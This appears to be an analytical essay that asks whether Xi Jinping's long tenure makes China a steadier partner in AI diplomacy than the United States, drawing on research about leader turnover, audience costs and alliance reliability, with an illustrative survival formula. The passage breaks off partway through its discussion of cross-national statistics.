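# Does Leadership Stability Make China a More Consistent Partner in AI Diplomacy?

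## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI diplomacy is how governments deal with each other over developing, trading and controlling artificial intelligence. It ranges from United Nations resolutions to private talks about keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions. China and the United States matter most because their companies build most of the leading systems. Xi Jinping has led China since November 2012. Since then, the American presidency has passed from Barack Obama to Donald Trump, to Joe Biden and back to Trump, and each new president has changed at least part of the country's AI policy. Many people infer from this contrast that a government that wants a lasting AI agreement should look to China as the steadier partner.

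### Who makes the claim

The strongest version runs as follows. Rules for AI take years to negotiate and longer to put into practice, so a signature is worth little if the next leader can disown it. The United States may change leaders every four years, and a layer of senior officials leaves with each president. There is a real case to point to. American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...*, that channel did not survive the American change of government. China had no such change. The leader who discussed AI with Biden in Lima in November 2024 was still in office to discuss it with Trump in Beijing in May 2026. (Asia Society mostly blames the loss of the Geneva channel on something else, namely that both sides had sent generalists with no technical capacity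 or authority over advanced AI.)

Hardly anyone states the full argument. The nearest official version comes from Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. In *Wang Yi* (2025), a statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang promised to "provide certainty to this uncertain world". A year later, in *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2026), also from the ministry, Wang told reporters that under Xi's stewardship, Chinese diplomacy "provides the most-needed stability and certainty to a world in turmoil". But Wang was answering a question about Xi's meetings with foreign leaders and spoke about diplomacy in general, without mentioning AI.

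Chinese statements about AI itself are more modest. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University professor who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, told state television in July 2026 that inclusive development was "China's consistent position", in remarks that Fudan University reproduced. Ren (2025), a professor at Fudan, writes in *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* that China has taken part in international rule-making on AI from the beginning, with the same principles in every kind of forum. Ren does not attribute this to Xi's long tenure. Lu and Cai (2025) provide the contrast with the United States in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, which traces how American AI policy changed from Trump's first term through Biden's to Trump's second.

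State media press the theme harder, and their coverage is useful only as evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that many observers saw China's diplomatic messages that March as an attempt to "project predictability". People's Daily Online (2026) complained that American institutions, companies and politicians were raising barriers to cooperation on AI only weeks after the two presidents had agreed to talk. *Conflicting views*, by two Russian academics in *China Daily* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026), states that Chinese policy documents "consistently stress" safeguards alongside innovation. The magazine *Beijing Review* came closest to the claim in the headline of *Beyond political cycles* (Peng and Zhang, 2026). The article reports that Yang Bin, a dean at Tsinghua, urged people to look past short-term political cycles, but he was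 talking about sustainability, and the article does not compare China's steadiness with anyone else's.

Analysts outside China give the claim better support. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, by Laura Caroli and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, compares what governments told the UN in September 2025 with what they had said before. It finds China's stance "broadly coherent with past positioning" and the American one a sharper break. Emmie Hine, a researcher at Yale, calls China "more consistent in its governance strategy" in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race for superhuman AI, goes furthest, writing in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) that China has "consistently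 signaled a willingness to engage" since at least 2017.

All three findings are narrower than the claim. Caroli and Mande compare speeches and signatures. Hine mainly describes China's domestic plans and regulations, and adds that American administrations also show more continuity than people assume, since each has set out to beat China. Every dated statement in MIRI's list comes from 2023 or later, and several come from individual scientists. The 2017 date rests on one development plan in a footnote. Caroli and Mande, Hine, and MIRI do not say that China has been consistent *because* the same man has been in charge. That causal link is an inference, and it is the part of the claim that most needs testing.

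### Xi Jinping and the party-state

The Communist Party made Xi its general secretary and the chairman of its Central Military Commission in November 2012, and the national legislature elected him president in March 2013. His power comes from the party and military posts. The presidency is largely ceremonial, but it was the only one of the three posts with a formal limit of two five-year terms, which the legislature removed from the constitution in March 2018. Xi began a third term as party leader in October 2022 and as president in March 2023. The next party congress, which will choose the leadership again, is due in 2027. No law limits how long Xi can stay in office, so outsiders can't date the next change of leader in Beijing as they can the next possible change of president in Washington.

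The party decides foreign policy and the state carries it out. The party's senior foreign policy body is the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs does the negotiating, and since at least July 2026 it has had a Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, according to its own *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press Conference* (2026). The ministry can speak for China on AI but, as Asia Society explains, it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the bodies that run AI at home. Those include the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and much of AI, the planning commission, the industry ministry, the police and the army.

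A speech by Xi can set the wording that other Chinese officials use. Xi addressed an AI conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, and the next day an assistant foreign minister told delegates that the speech had set out China's position comprehensively and systematically (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). This kind of repetition is easy for a centralised government, which is a reason not to read too much into it.

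### Where governments discuss AI

The main forums are these:

- The UN General Assembly passes non-binding resolutions on AI, including an American-led one and a Chinese-sponsored one in 2024.
- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, launched in September 2025, is a yearly meeting open to every member state, and a scientific panel supplies it with evidence.
- The AI summits, held so far at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, usually end in a declaration that governments may sign or refuse.
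- The World AI Conference in Shanghai is China's own yearly event and the place where it proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body founded in July 2026.
- The G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, deal with AI as one subject among many.
- Official talks between China and the United States began in Geneva in 2024. Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to launch a new dialogue, and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, described a session planned for that September under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the American side.
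- Unofficial talks let scholars and former officials try out ideas, as in the series between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua that began in October 2019, according to Tsinghua University's CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

Most of these forums produce statements of principle, and very few produce promises specific enough for anyone to tell whether a government has broken them. Asia Society counts only one concrete understanding on AI between China and the United States, the November 2024 agreement in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

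### Three meanings of "consistent"

"Consistent partner" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from running them together.

*Position continuity* means a government says much the same thing about an issue over time. *Commitment reliability* means it does what it specifically agreed to do, including when that comes to work against its interests. *Predictability* means outsiders can foresee a change of policy and its direction.

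Suppose a country called Arvia tells the UN every year for a decade that governments should warn one another about dangerous AI failures. It then signs an agreement with a neighbour to report any serious failure within three days. When an Arvian system knocks out part of a power grid, the government keeps quiet for a month because the news would embarrass its leaders. Arvia's speeches have not changed, so its position continuity is perfect, but its commitment reliability is very poor because it broke the agreement the first time that keeping it would have hurt its leaders. Its behaviour was still quite predictable if the neighbour's analysts had long expected silence whenever Arvia's leaders faced embarrassment.

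Elections can produce the reverse. If a candidate spends a year promising to scrap a policy, then wins and scraps it, the change breaks position continuity, but anyone following the news could have predicted it.

Nearly all the evidence from the claim's proponents concerns position continuity. A government choosing a partner for an agreement should care more about commitment reliability, because it can work with a partner whose stated positions change as long as that partner keeps its commitments. Position continuity is also easy to maintain when the position is general. Any government could repeat for twenty years that AI should be safe and benefit everyone, and its partners would learn almost nothing about what it would do under pressure.

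### Reasons to doubt the claim

One objection is that China's policy can change in secret. The party's commissions deliberate in private, with no opposition party to question them, so a leader who stays in office can still change course, and foreigners may not learn of it until the day it is announced. Domestic policy does change. A classifier trained for *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) found 18 outright reversals in Chinese AI policy documents from 1980 to 2024. All of them came under Xi, but so did nearly all the changes of any kind that it counted. This objection mostly concerns predictability. Secretive governments can also be slow to change their policies, and if a policy never changes, outsiders have no changes to predict.

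Another objection is that Xi stays in power while the people and agencies under him keep changing. Asia Society describes a system in which many bodies have a claim to govern AI but none has clear authority over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Xi has divided the subject among several senior leaders, and purges have reached a former head of the army's science and technology commission. The diplomats who sign an agreement may not control the agencies that would have to honour it, so a promise could fail even if Xi and the negotiators meant it. But Asia Society finds much the same gap between expertise and authority in Washington, so the objection weakens the case for China's consistency without showing that the United States is more consistent.

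The charge of opportunism is a more serious challenge, because even if China's statements have all been consistent, Xi's tenure may not be the reason. On this view, China supports UN-led governance because it currently benefits from doing so. Caroli and Mande, in the CSIS analysis, think the Communist Party sees the UN as a place to weaken American leadership and gain influence as the United States withdraws. Chatham House's *The Chinese foreign minister's press conference showed Beijing is still reticent* (2025) likewise describes a hope that Chinese leadership will fill a vacuum. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, sees China positioning itself as a rule-maker where Western influence is fading. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, acknowledge that China's engagement may have been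 more performance than substance, but still expect it to bring diplomatic rewards.

Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, goes further and disputes the continuity itself. Basu argues that China used to seek influence mainly by exporting networks, surveillance equipment and technical standards, and is now pivoting towards rewriting global norms, helped by America's retreat. Some Chinese documents state the commercial motive openly. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, quotes an expert commentary published with the CAC's AI safety framework. The commentary says the framework will help win international trust and so lay the ground for Chinese AI to expand abroad.

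Acting from interest does not make China a bad partner, since a state can be extremely steady for as long as its interest lasts. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) predicts that self-interest will guide the decisive choices in both China and the United States. But if interest explains China's steadiness, a partner should watch China's interests more than who leads it. Xi's remaining in office would not guarantee continuity once those interests changed, and a successor with the same interests might carry on as before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* applies this point to the hardest case, an AI safety agreement with the United States. It argues that no effective agreement is possible as long as China thinks it can catch up in AI and does not fear reprisal for cheating.

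### What would count as evidence

Evidence of position continuity would be a specific position that China kept despite having a reason to drop it. A fair test is to compare Chinese texts from before and after the United States withdrew from global AI governance, or from before and after China's own models became competitive. A slogan that stays the same while its practical meaning changes should count against the claim.

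Testing commitment reliability requires a definite promise, a time when the country had a reason to break it, and a way for outsiders to check whether it was kept. A broken promise is strong evidence of unreliability unless the other side broke its part first, but a kept promise is weak evidence of reliability if there was no reason to break it. The best evidence on predictability would be forecasts recorded before a policy changed. Explanations given afterwards are much weaker evidence, since almost any decision looks natural in hindsight.

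Whether Xi's long tenure helps make China consistent needs a separate test. The case for it would be stronger if China had been steadier than we would expect from its interests alone, or if long-serving leaders elsewhere also kept their international promises better. It would be weaker if American policy had been just as steady wherever presidents of both parties saw the same interest.

The evidence is limited to a single leader. Xi took power before AI diplomacy existed in any recognisable form, so nobody can compare China's AI diplomacy under him with its AI diplomacy under someone else. Throughout that time, China has also remained a one-party state and the challenger to an American lead. Xi's continued leadership, one-party rule or China's position as challenger could each produce steady statements, and reading more Chinese statements will not separate their effects.

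Other kinds of evidence only partly solve the problem. Statistics on many countries cover many changes of leader, but they average over states that are mostly very unlike China. China's record on trade or climate includes more promises that came under strain, but the stakes and the means of checking compliance differ from those in AI. News of dismissals in Beijing shows who lost a job but seldom what happened to the policy. Evidence on the American side of the comparison is also limited to three handovers of power since 2012, two of them to Donald Trump.

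## Theory: why long tenure could make promises firmer or weaker

### An old argument about democracies

People have argued since ancient Greece about whether governments that answer to the public can keep their promises to other states. In 411 BC, oligarchs who had overthrown the Athenian democracy told the king of Sparta that he had better reason to make peace with them than with "the inconstant commons". They were promoting themselves, much as Wang Yi was when he offered certainty to an uncertain world. *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (Gaubatz 1996) quotes Thucydides' account of the oligarchs' offer and contrasts it with Machiavelli's view that republics kept their agreements far better than princes, who had broken treaties for very small gains.

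In *Democracy in America* (1835), Tocqueville made the best-known case that democracies are "decidedly inferior" in the conduct of foreign relations, because they struggle to stick to a plan, can't keep it secret and won't wait patiently for results. He wrote that during the French Revolution, Americans sympathised so strongly with France that only George Washington's stubbornness and popularity stopped them from going to war with Britain against their own interests. Rice University's *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies* summarises the worry as the effect of frequent changes of leader, though Tocqueville put more weight on public passion in his pages on foreign affairs.

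Tocqueville's argument gives the claim about Xi only weak support. He admired aristocracies for their steady purpose, and an aristocracy outlives its members. He trusted single rulers less because a king's judgment can be biased, his resolve can weaken, and he "is not immortal". If Tocqueville was right, the Communist Party's long hold on power might be a reason to trust Beijing's promises, but the concentration of power in Xi would be a reason to trust them less.

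### Reputation and the missing successor

The modern case for long tenure comes from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, two governments gain if both keep a deal, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. Both cheat if they play only once, but if they expect to play for years, the fear of losing later cooperation can lead them to keep the deal.

Suppose keeping an AI agreement is worth one unit a year to a leader, while breaking it is worth three units at once and nothing afterwards. A leader with two years left in office does better by breaking it, but one with ten years left would give up ten units to gain three. So a leader who expects to stay has more to lose from a reputation for cheating.

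*Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) models a government that refuses to cooperate with any foreign leader who has cheated it but is willing to start again with that leader's successor. The bad reputation belongs to the leader personally, so one who plans to stay for another decade would carry it for that long.

The same model also gives a reason to doubt the claim. Because a new leader can restore cooperation, citizens have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, and the fear of losing office helps keep leaders honest. The follow-up paper, *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005), adds that citizens will do this only if removing the leader isn't too difficult or risky for them. In China it would be very difficult and risky. A long-serving Chinese leader caught cheating might therefore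 lose foreign cooperation for many years, but his firm grip on office gives him less reason to fear removal.

Long tenure could also make promises firmer because no rival is waiting to undo the deal. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) explains that cooperation usually requires early sacrifices, such as changing what a country produces or training its troops to work with foreign ones, while the benefits arrive over many years. A government will only make those sacrifices if it expects the deal to last. This would apply to an AI agreement that required a country to open its data centres to inspectors or hold back a military system. An American president whose opponent has vowed to scrap such an agreement can't offer much assurance that it will last past the next election, while Xi can at least promise that no election will bring in an opponent.

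The argument that no successor will come in and abandon the agreement is stronger than the argument about reputation. Concern for reputation deters a leader from cheating only if the other side can detect it and has something valuable to withhold, and both are doubtful for frontier AI. The gain from cheating must also be small enough. If breaking the agreement brought a decisive military lead, and so was worth twenty units instead of three, even the leader with ten years left would break it.

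### Constraints and supporting coalitions

A leader who can make a promise without anyone's approval can usually break it the same way. Domestic constraints, such as legislatures and courts, make promises harder to break, and Mattes gives several examples. Trump complained about NATO throughout his first term, but the United States never left, partly because Congress voted overwhelmingly in support of NATO. Congress also stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. South Africa's government planned to leave the International Criminal Court until a court ruled that it needed parliament's approval. In the Philippines, President Rodrigo Duterte's announced turn from the United States towards China never really happened, partly because the American alliance was so ingrained in the bureaucracy.

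Chinese ministries can delay carrying out an agreement too, but no Chinese court or legislature can make Xi keep one. He can therefore reverse course more easily than most elected leaders can.

Gaubatz argues that the values and institutions of liberal democracies should help them keep commitments even when public opinion changes, and he cites the durability of alliances between democracies as evidence. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, object that a durable alliance need not be a reliable one. States sign alliances to make their promises more believable, so some alliances may last longer only because their members find a written commitment more useful. An alliance can also last for decades because no one ever tests it.

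Constraints on American presidents may do little to make AI commitments firmer. They protect commitments that pass through Congress or the courts, but most of what governments have agreed on AI consists of declarations and understandings between leaders, which a president can drop alone. If the United States put an AI agreement into a treaty or a statute, these constraints would matter much more.

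Apart from any constraints on what leaders can do, their supporters affect which policies they want. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) argues that foreign policy tends to change when a new leader depends on different groups from the last one, and that this effect is weaker in democracies. An American president needs roughly half the vote, while an oligarchy may need the support of only 5% of the population and a personalist ruler even fewer people. Two coalitions that each contain half the voters are likely to share many members, but two small cliques may share none. Mattes thinks this helps explain why Biden kept much of Trump's trade policy, since both courted blue-collar workers. Cross-national statistics mostly support the theory, with trade as the main exception.

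This argument is about what happens when a leader leaves, so it doesn't directly predict how Xi will behave while he stays. It does suggest that a successor with a different small circle of supporters could change a great deal. A small circle may also matter while a leader is still in office, because he has fewer people to win over before changing course.

Mattes also worries about the United States, where deep polarisation can make undoing the other party's work a goal in itself, regardless of voters' interests. A democracy that weakens its courts and legislature loses some of the stability the theory predicts.

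### Audience costs

*Audience costs* are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public commitment and then backing down. Most of the research concerns military threats, but the reasoning extends to promises. If a leader would lose support by breaking a promise, foreigners have more reason to believe it. Scholars long assumed that democratic leaders were more credible because voters can remove them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco 2018) finds that a free press and the rules for appointing or removing the executive help determine how large audience costs are. China has no free press and its voters can't remove Xi, so by this reasoning breaking a promise should do him little political damage.

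In 2008, the American political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged the assumption of a democratic advantage. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen 2018) recounts the three conditions under which she expects authoritarian leaders to face audience costs. A domestic audience must be able to punish the leader, that audience must dislike backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that punishment is possible. A party elite can punish a leader as well as voters can, as Nikita Khrushchev's Soviet colleagues did when they removed him in 1964.

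But Weeks made an exception for personalist rule. Where the leader controls the security services and senior appointments, insiders can't safely organise against him, and many would lose their own posts if he fell. Weeks's reply therefore helps China's case only to the extent that the party can still restrain Xi.

Li and Chen looked for audience costs among ordinary Chinese citizens. In two online surveys in 2014, they gave 3,261 adults a story in which one country invades another. Some read that China stayed out, and others read that China threatened to intervene and then backed down. The empty threat raised disapproval of the government by 12 percentage points, compared with 16 points in the American experiment they were replicating. The gap between the two countries was much wider when the government had fought and lost soldiers before backing down, which raised disapproval by 13 points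 in China and 32 in the United States.

Their third survey, in May 2015, is closer to AI diplomacy because it concerned a promise. The 2,114 respondents read about a UN peacekeeping mission that China either declined to join or promised to join. Disapproval was 8.7 points higher when China broke its promise, by never sending troops or by withdrawing them midway, than when it declined to join. Of the people who disapproved and gave a reason, 62% mentioned damage to China's international reputation.

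So Chinese citizens seem to mind when their government breaks its word, but it is less clear whether their leaders need to care. Party members reacted less strongly to empty threats than other people did (6.3 points against 11), although under Weeks's theory anyone able to remove a leader would be in the party. The respondents were also younger, better educated and more urban than the Chinese population as a whole, and they answered several years before China abolished the presidential term limit.

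*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on how Chinese citizens judge their government's handling of territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. If people judge promises in the same way, a Chinese leader would lose some public support for breaking a definite commitment on AI, but very little for letting a general principle lapse.

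Audience costs also can't make a promise credible unless foreigners believe they exist. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans in October 2025 how the people of an unnamed country would judge a leader who made an empty threat against an American military base. Respondents expected approval to fall by 27.1 points for an elected leader and 30.0 for a dictator, a difference that was not statistically significant. Americans don't seem to assume that only elected leaders lose approval for backing down. Diplomats who study China's government may see it differently, and the question was about a threat rather than a promise.

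### Information and secrecy

A leader has to hear about a breach to prevent it, just as the public has to hear about one to punish it. People who fear a ruler have good reason to keep bad news from him. If China promised to report serious AI accidents, a laboratory might hide one because its managers feared dismissal. The ministry in charge might then report full compliance, and Xi could break his promise without deciding to. Poor information could also lead him to promise things his agencies can't deliver, or to reverse a policy abruptly because he learned too late that it was failing.

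Elected leaders also surround themselves with loyalists, but they usually hear bad news anyway from a free press and an opposition party. Chinese leaders can get some of it from social media, which the government watches closely. In Li and Chen's first survey, about three-quarters of the people who disapproved of the government's conduct said they would post or forward comments online. But leaders can't learn from social media about problems in a military AI programme that the public has never heard of.

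Tocqueville counted secrecy among the strengths of undemocratic governments. It helps a state pursue its own plans, but it is a drawback for that state's partner because policy can change without warning and the government can cheat with less risk of exposure. The second problem weakens the reputation argument, since a partner can't punish cheating it doesn't detect.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these arguments fit together. Suppose two countries each sign an eight-year AI agreement, and only one of them holds elections. The chance that a country is still keeping its commitment at the end is:

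**Survival = (1 − w)^T × (1 − pq)^n**

Here *w* is the chance that a sitting leader reverses the commitment in any one year, and *T* is the length of the agreement in years. *n* is the number of elections, *p* is the chance that an election changes who holds power, and *q* is the chance that the new government then abandons the deal. The first part of the formula is the chance that the commitment survives one year under a sitting leader, multiplied by itself for every year of the agreement. The second part does the same for elections. An election ends the deal only if power changes hands and the winner drops it, which has probability *p* times *q*.

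In this example, the country with elections has a *w* of 2%, because constraints make reversal hard, and it holds two elections with *p* and *q* both at 50%. The deal has an 85% chance of surviving its sitting leaders. Each election carries a 25% risk of ending the deal, so the chance of surviving both is 56%. Multiplying 85% by 56% gives an overall survival chance of about 48%.

Only the first part applies to the country without elections. If weak constraints raise its *w* to 8%, the deal has about a 51% chance of surviving. The country is then a slightly better partner, even though its sitting leader is four times as likely as the other country's to break the promise in any given year. The advantage disappears when *w* reaches about 8.8%.

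| Yearly chance of reversal (*w*) | Survival over eight years with no elections |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 8% | 51% |
| 8.8% | 48% |
| 12% | 36% |

So the claim about China depends on *w*, which can't be inferred from a leader's tenure. A partner who knows that Xi faces no election can infer that *n* is zero, but *w* could still be 2% or 12%. The reputation argument is a reason to expect a low figure, and the arguments about constraints and information are reasons to expect a high one. Only a record of specific commitments could settle the matter, and a short record is weak evidence. The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons is about two years old, and even a country with a *w* of 8.8% would have an 83% chance of keeping a promise for that long.

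The result is just as sensitive to American politics. If both parties wanted the agreement and *q* were 10%, the chance of survival in the country with elections would rise to 77%, and the country without elections would need a *w* of about 3.2% or less to match it. If polarisation pushed *q* to 100%, survival would fall to 21%, and the country without elections would have the better chance if its *w* were below about 17.6%. An agreement that achieves its purpose within three years of an inauguration faces no presidential election, so the country with the lower *w* is the better partner.

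The formula leaves out succession. A leader without a fixed term still leaves eventually, and the chance of leaving rises with age. Suppose the leader of the country without elections had a 30% chance of leaving during the eight years, and a successor had a 50% chance of then abandoning the deal. The deal's chance of surviving would drop from 51% to about 44%, lower than in the country with elections.

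The formula also holds *w* constant from year to year, but a leader is much more likely to break a promise once keeping it becomes burdensome. It leaves out quiet cheating and the possibility that a later government will revive a deal that an earlier one dropped. It doesn't distinguish expected reversals from unexpected ones, even though a partner can prepare for an election more easily than for a sitting leader's change of mind.

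## Statistics on leadership change and foreign policy across countries

Replacing the invented numbers in the worked example would require estimating how often new leaders abandon their predecessors' agreements (*q*) and how often sitting leaders go back on their own (*w*). Political scientists know a fair amount about new leaders, because countries change leaders often and the dates are easy to find. They know much less about sitting leaders, which is a problem here because Xi has been in office for the whole history of AI diplomacy.

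### Coding a change of supporters

Counting new leaders is a poor way to measure political change. When a prime minister retires in favour of a party colleague, much the same voters and interest groups still support the government, so there is little reason to expect a new foreign policy. Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016) therefore built CHISOLS ("change in source of leader support"), a dataset that identifies when a new leader's main support comes from different groups in society than the previous leader's did. It covers every country with more than 500,000 people, originally from 1919 to 2008 and later extended to 2018.

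The coders first establish who led a country and when that person took over. They then work out which groups the leader needed to hold power and compare them with the groups that supported the previous leader. The yearly count of changes leaves out minor ones and any that lasted 30 days or less, according to QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, an entry in a Swedish research institute's data catalogue.

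The change from Obama to Trump was clear-cut because Trump relied on a different party's voters. Germany's change from Angela Merkel to Olaf Scholz in 2021 was less clear-cut. Mattes expected little change in German foreign policy because Scholz's Social Democrats had already governed in coalition with Merkel's party.

China fits the scheme badly. The definition compares each leader with the one before, so it can't register when a sitting leader replaces the supporters who brought him to power. Even if Xi's backers today were entirely different from those of 2012, the data would show no change. The dataset's regime types have a similar limitation. According to QoG's *Whether the state is a single-party regime in the year*, the single-party category includes hybrids in which one person dominates the party, so China could move from collective to personalist rule without changing category.

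### Policy after a change of supporters

Leeds and Mattes tested their theory about supporting coalitions on foreign policy from 1919 to 2018. They chose four policy areas that differ in how sharply they divide the public, how freely a leader can act alone and how far international law applies.

| Policy area | What Leeds and Mattes measured | What followed when a leader with different supporters took over |
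|---|---|---|
| Alliances | Shifts in a country's military alliances | More change, mainly in nondemocracies |
| UN voting | Shifts in General Assembly votes from one year to the next | More change, mainly in nondemocracies |
| Sanctions | Whether a country ended sanctions it had threatened or imposed | More change, once the United States is left out |
| Trade | Changes in imports between pairs of countries | More change in democracies and nondemocracies alike |

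Leeds and Mattes conclude that the foreign policies of democracies are at least as stable as those of nondemocracies, and often more stable. If they are right, the usual worry that elections make foreign policy less consistent is wrong as a generalisation, though it could still be correct about particular countries or decades.

The effect of new supporters on sanctions shows up only when the United States is excluded from the data, because American presidents of both parties have used sanctions so steadily. This is evidence of American steadiness, but it concerns pressure on adversaries, and a government could keep up its sanctions for decades while abandoning agreements with its friends.

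UN voting is the area that most resembles current AI diplomacy. Like most of what governments have agreed on AI, a General Assembly vote is usually up to the executive, attracts little public attention and isn't binding. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) found that countries shifted their UN voting when a leader with different supporters came to power, especially in nondemocracies.

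When a new leader relies on different supporters, democracies' UN votes change less than those of non-democracies, even though legislatures and courts have little say over those votes. The overlap between successive winning coalitions could explain this. Legislatures and courts also have little say over informal AI understandings, so the result gives some reason to think that even an informal AI policy can outlast an election. However, it is evidence only that governments keep the same positions, since a General Assembly vote rarely requires a government to give up much.

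*Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly* (Smith 2016) measured how closely each country voted with the United States and similarly found that a new leader made realignment more likely, especially in nondemocracies where the leader answered to a small group. Friends of the United States typically moved away from its voting positions, while its opponents moved closer to them. A change of leader in a hostile state can therefore benefit its rivals, and a partner that wants China's AI policy to change has no reason to value continuity for its own sake.

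Li and Zha (2024) studied the policies of 154 countries towards China from 1972 to 2015 and found that new leaders brought the largest realignments in countries with middle-sized supporting coalitions, and smaller ones where the coalition was very large or very small. Policy swings may therefore not simply grow as coalitions shrink. It isn't obvious where China belongs in this range. Its coalition is tiny if only a few dozen senior officials and generals count, but it could be middle-sized if the party's wider elite counts.

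Treaties are better evidence of reliability than votes and speeches, which commit a government to less. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied which bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001 a member abandoned before the agreed end date. Early abandonment is a better measure of reliability than an alliance's duration, because a government that lets a treaty expire on schedule has kept its word. A change to a leader with different supporters made early abandonment more likely in nondemocracies but had no effect in democracies.

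This result is the strongest single piece of evidence against the claim that leadership stability makes China a more consistent partner, because it concerns commitments and tests the effect of a change of leader, which is supposed to make democracies unreliable. However, it covers only alliances, which governments negotiate carefully, with a written end date and often a legislature's approval. No AI agreement between China and the United States has yet had all of those features.

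The studies disagree about trade. Leeds and Mattes found that democracies changed their trade after a change of supporters just as nondemocracies did, and Mattes points out that trade is highly salient and has clear winners and losers. But McGillivray and Smith, whose model of personal reputations appeared in the theory section, found in a 2004 study that replacing a leader disrupted trade between countries much more when the leader depended on a small coalition than in a democracy. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found a similar pattern in formal disputes at the World Trade Organization. A change of leader in an autocracy greatly raised the risk of a new dispute, while a change in a democracy didn't raise it and may have lowered it.

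The difference may arise partly because import flows and formal disputes measure different things. A new government can alter imports through tariffs, subsidies or exchange rates without prompting a formal complaint. Rosendorff and Smith also found that democratic leaders file more disputes than autocrats overall. So a democracy may be a more quarrelsome trading partner from year to year without becoming more so after an election.

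The disagreement matters because AI policy includes a lot of trade policy. A joint statement on AI safety resembles a UN vote, but a deal on advanced chips or access to foreign cloud computing would create winners and losers at home, much as a tariff does. If Leeds and Mattes are right about trade, a change of party in the United States is more likely to undo an American commitment on chips than an American position on safety.

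### Promises that came due in war

All of these studies look at what happens around a change of leader. Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) more directly examines whether states did what their alliance treaties required once a war broke out. States kept commitments made between 1816 and 1944 about 75% of the time.

The figure is so high partly because alliances are burdensome to form, so leaders mostly avoid signing ones they don't expect to honour. Leeds therefore looked for the causes of the other 25% in changes since the signing and in factors that reduced the consequences of breaking the treaty. A state was more likely to break its promise if its power or its way of making policy had changed. Nondemocracies and major powers were also more likely to do so, and Leeds argues that both suffer less for going back on their word.

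On this evidence, China would show most of the warning signs. It is a nondemocracy and a major power, its power has grown enormously, and its policymaking changed when authority moved towards Xi. The United States is also a major power whose relative power has changed. But the data end five years before the People's Republic was founded and cover a world without nuclear weapons. The 75% figure doesn't apply to AI either. Leaders give up very little by signing statements on AI, so there is much less reason to think they sign only the ones they mean to keep.

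In 2004, Gartzke and Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion about democracies, finding them less likely than other states to help their allies when fighting began. They argue that public preferences and governments change, so the people who have to honour a promise may not be the ones who wanted it. This is close to the popular argument about American elections.

The two results differ at least partly because the studies define unreliability differently. Leeds compared a state's conduct with the detailed terms of its treaty, so a country that stayed out of a war the treaty didn't cover had not violated it. The same country looks unreliable if the test is whether an ally joined the fighting. Democracies could do badly on that test and well on Leeds's if they tend to sign narrower treaties or read them more literally.

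Leeds's measure is the better one for commitment reliability. But Gartzke and Gleditsch have a point, because an ally left to fight alone is hardly better off if the treaty allowed it. A vague AI agreement could create the same problem. A government that had promised to "share information as appropriate" about dangerous systems could stay silent through a crisis without technically breaking its word.

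Neither study shows that long-serving leaders keep promises better. At most, Gartzke and Gleditsch give some evidence that democracies are worse partners, which is only half of the claim about China.

### Xi has had no successor to study

A larger problem is that most of these findings are about changes of leader, and China hasn't had one since 2012. The finding that nondemocracies change course more than democracies when a leader with new supporters takes over doesn't mean that they change course more in general, because they may have such handovers less often.

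Suppose every country has a 5% chance of breaking a certain kind of commitment in an ordinary year. When a leader with a new set of supporters takes power, the chance stays at 5% in a democracy but rises to 15% for one year in a nondemocracy, where such a change happens only once in 30 years. A researcher who looked only at those years would find the nondemocracy three times as likely to break a commitment. But its average risk over the 30 years would be about 5.3% a year, and a partner would hardly notice the difference.

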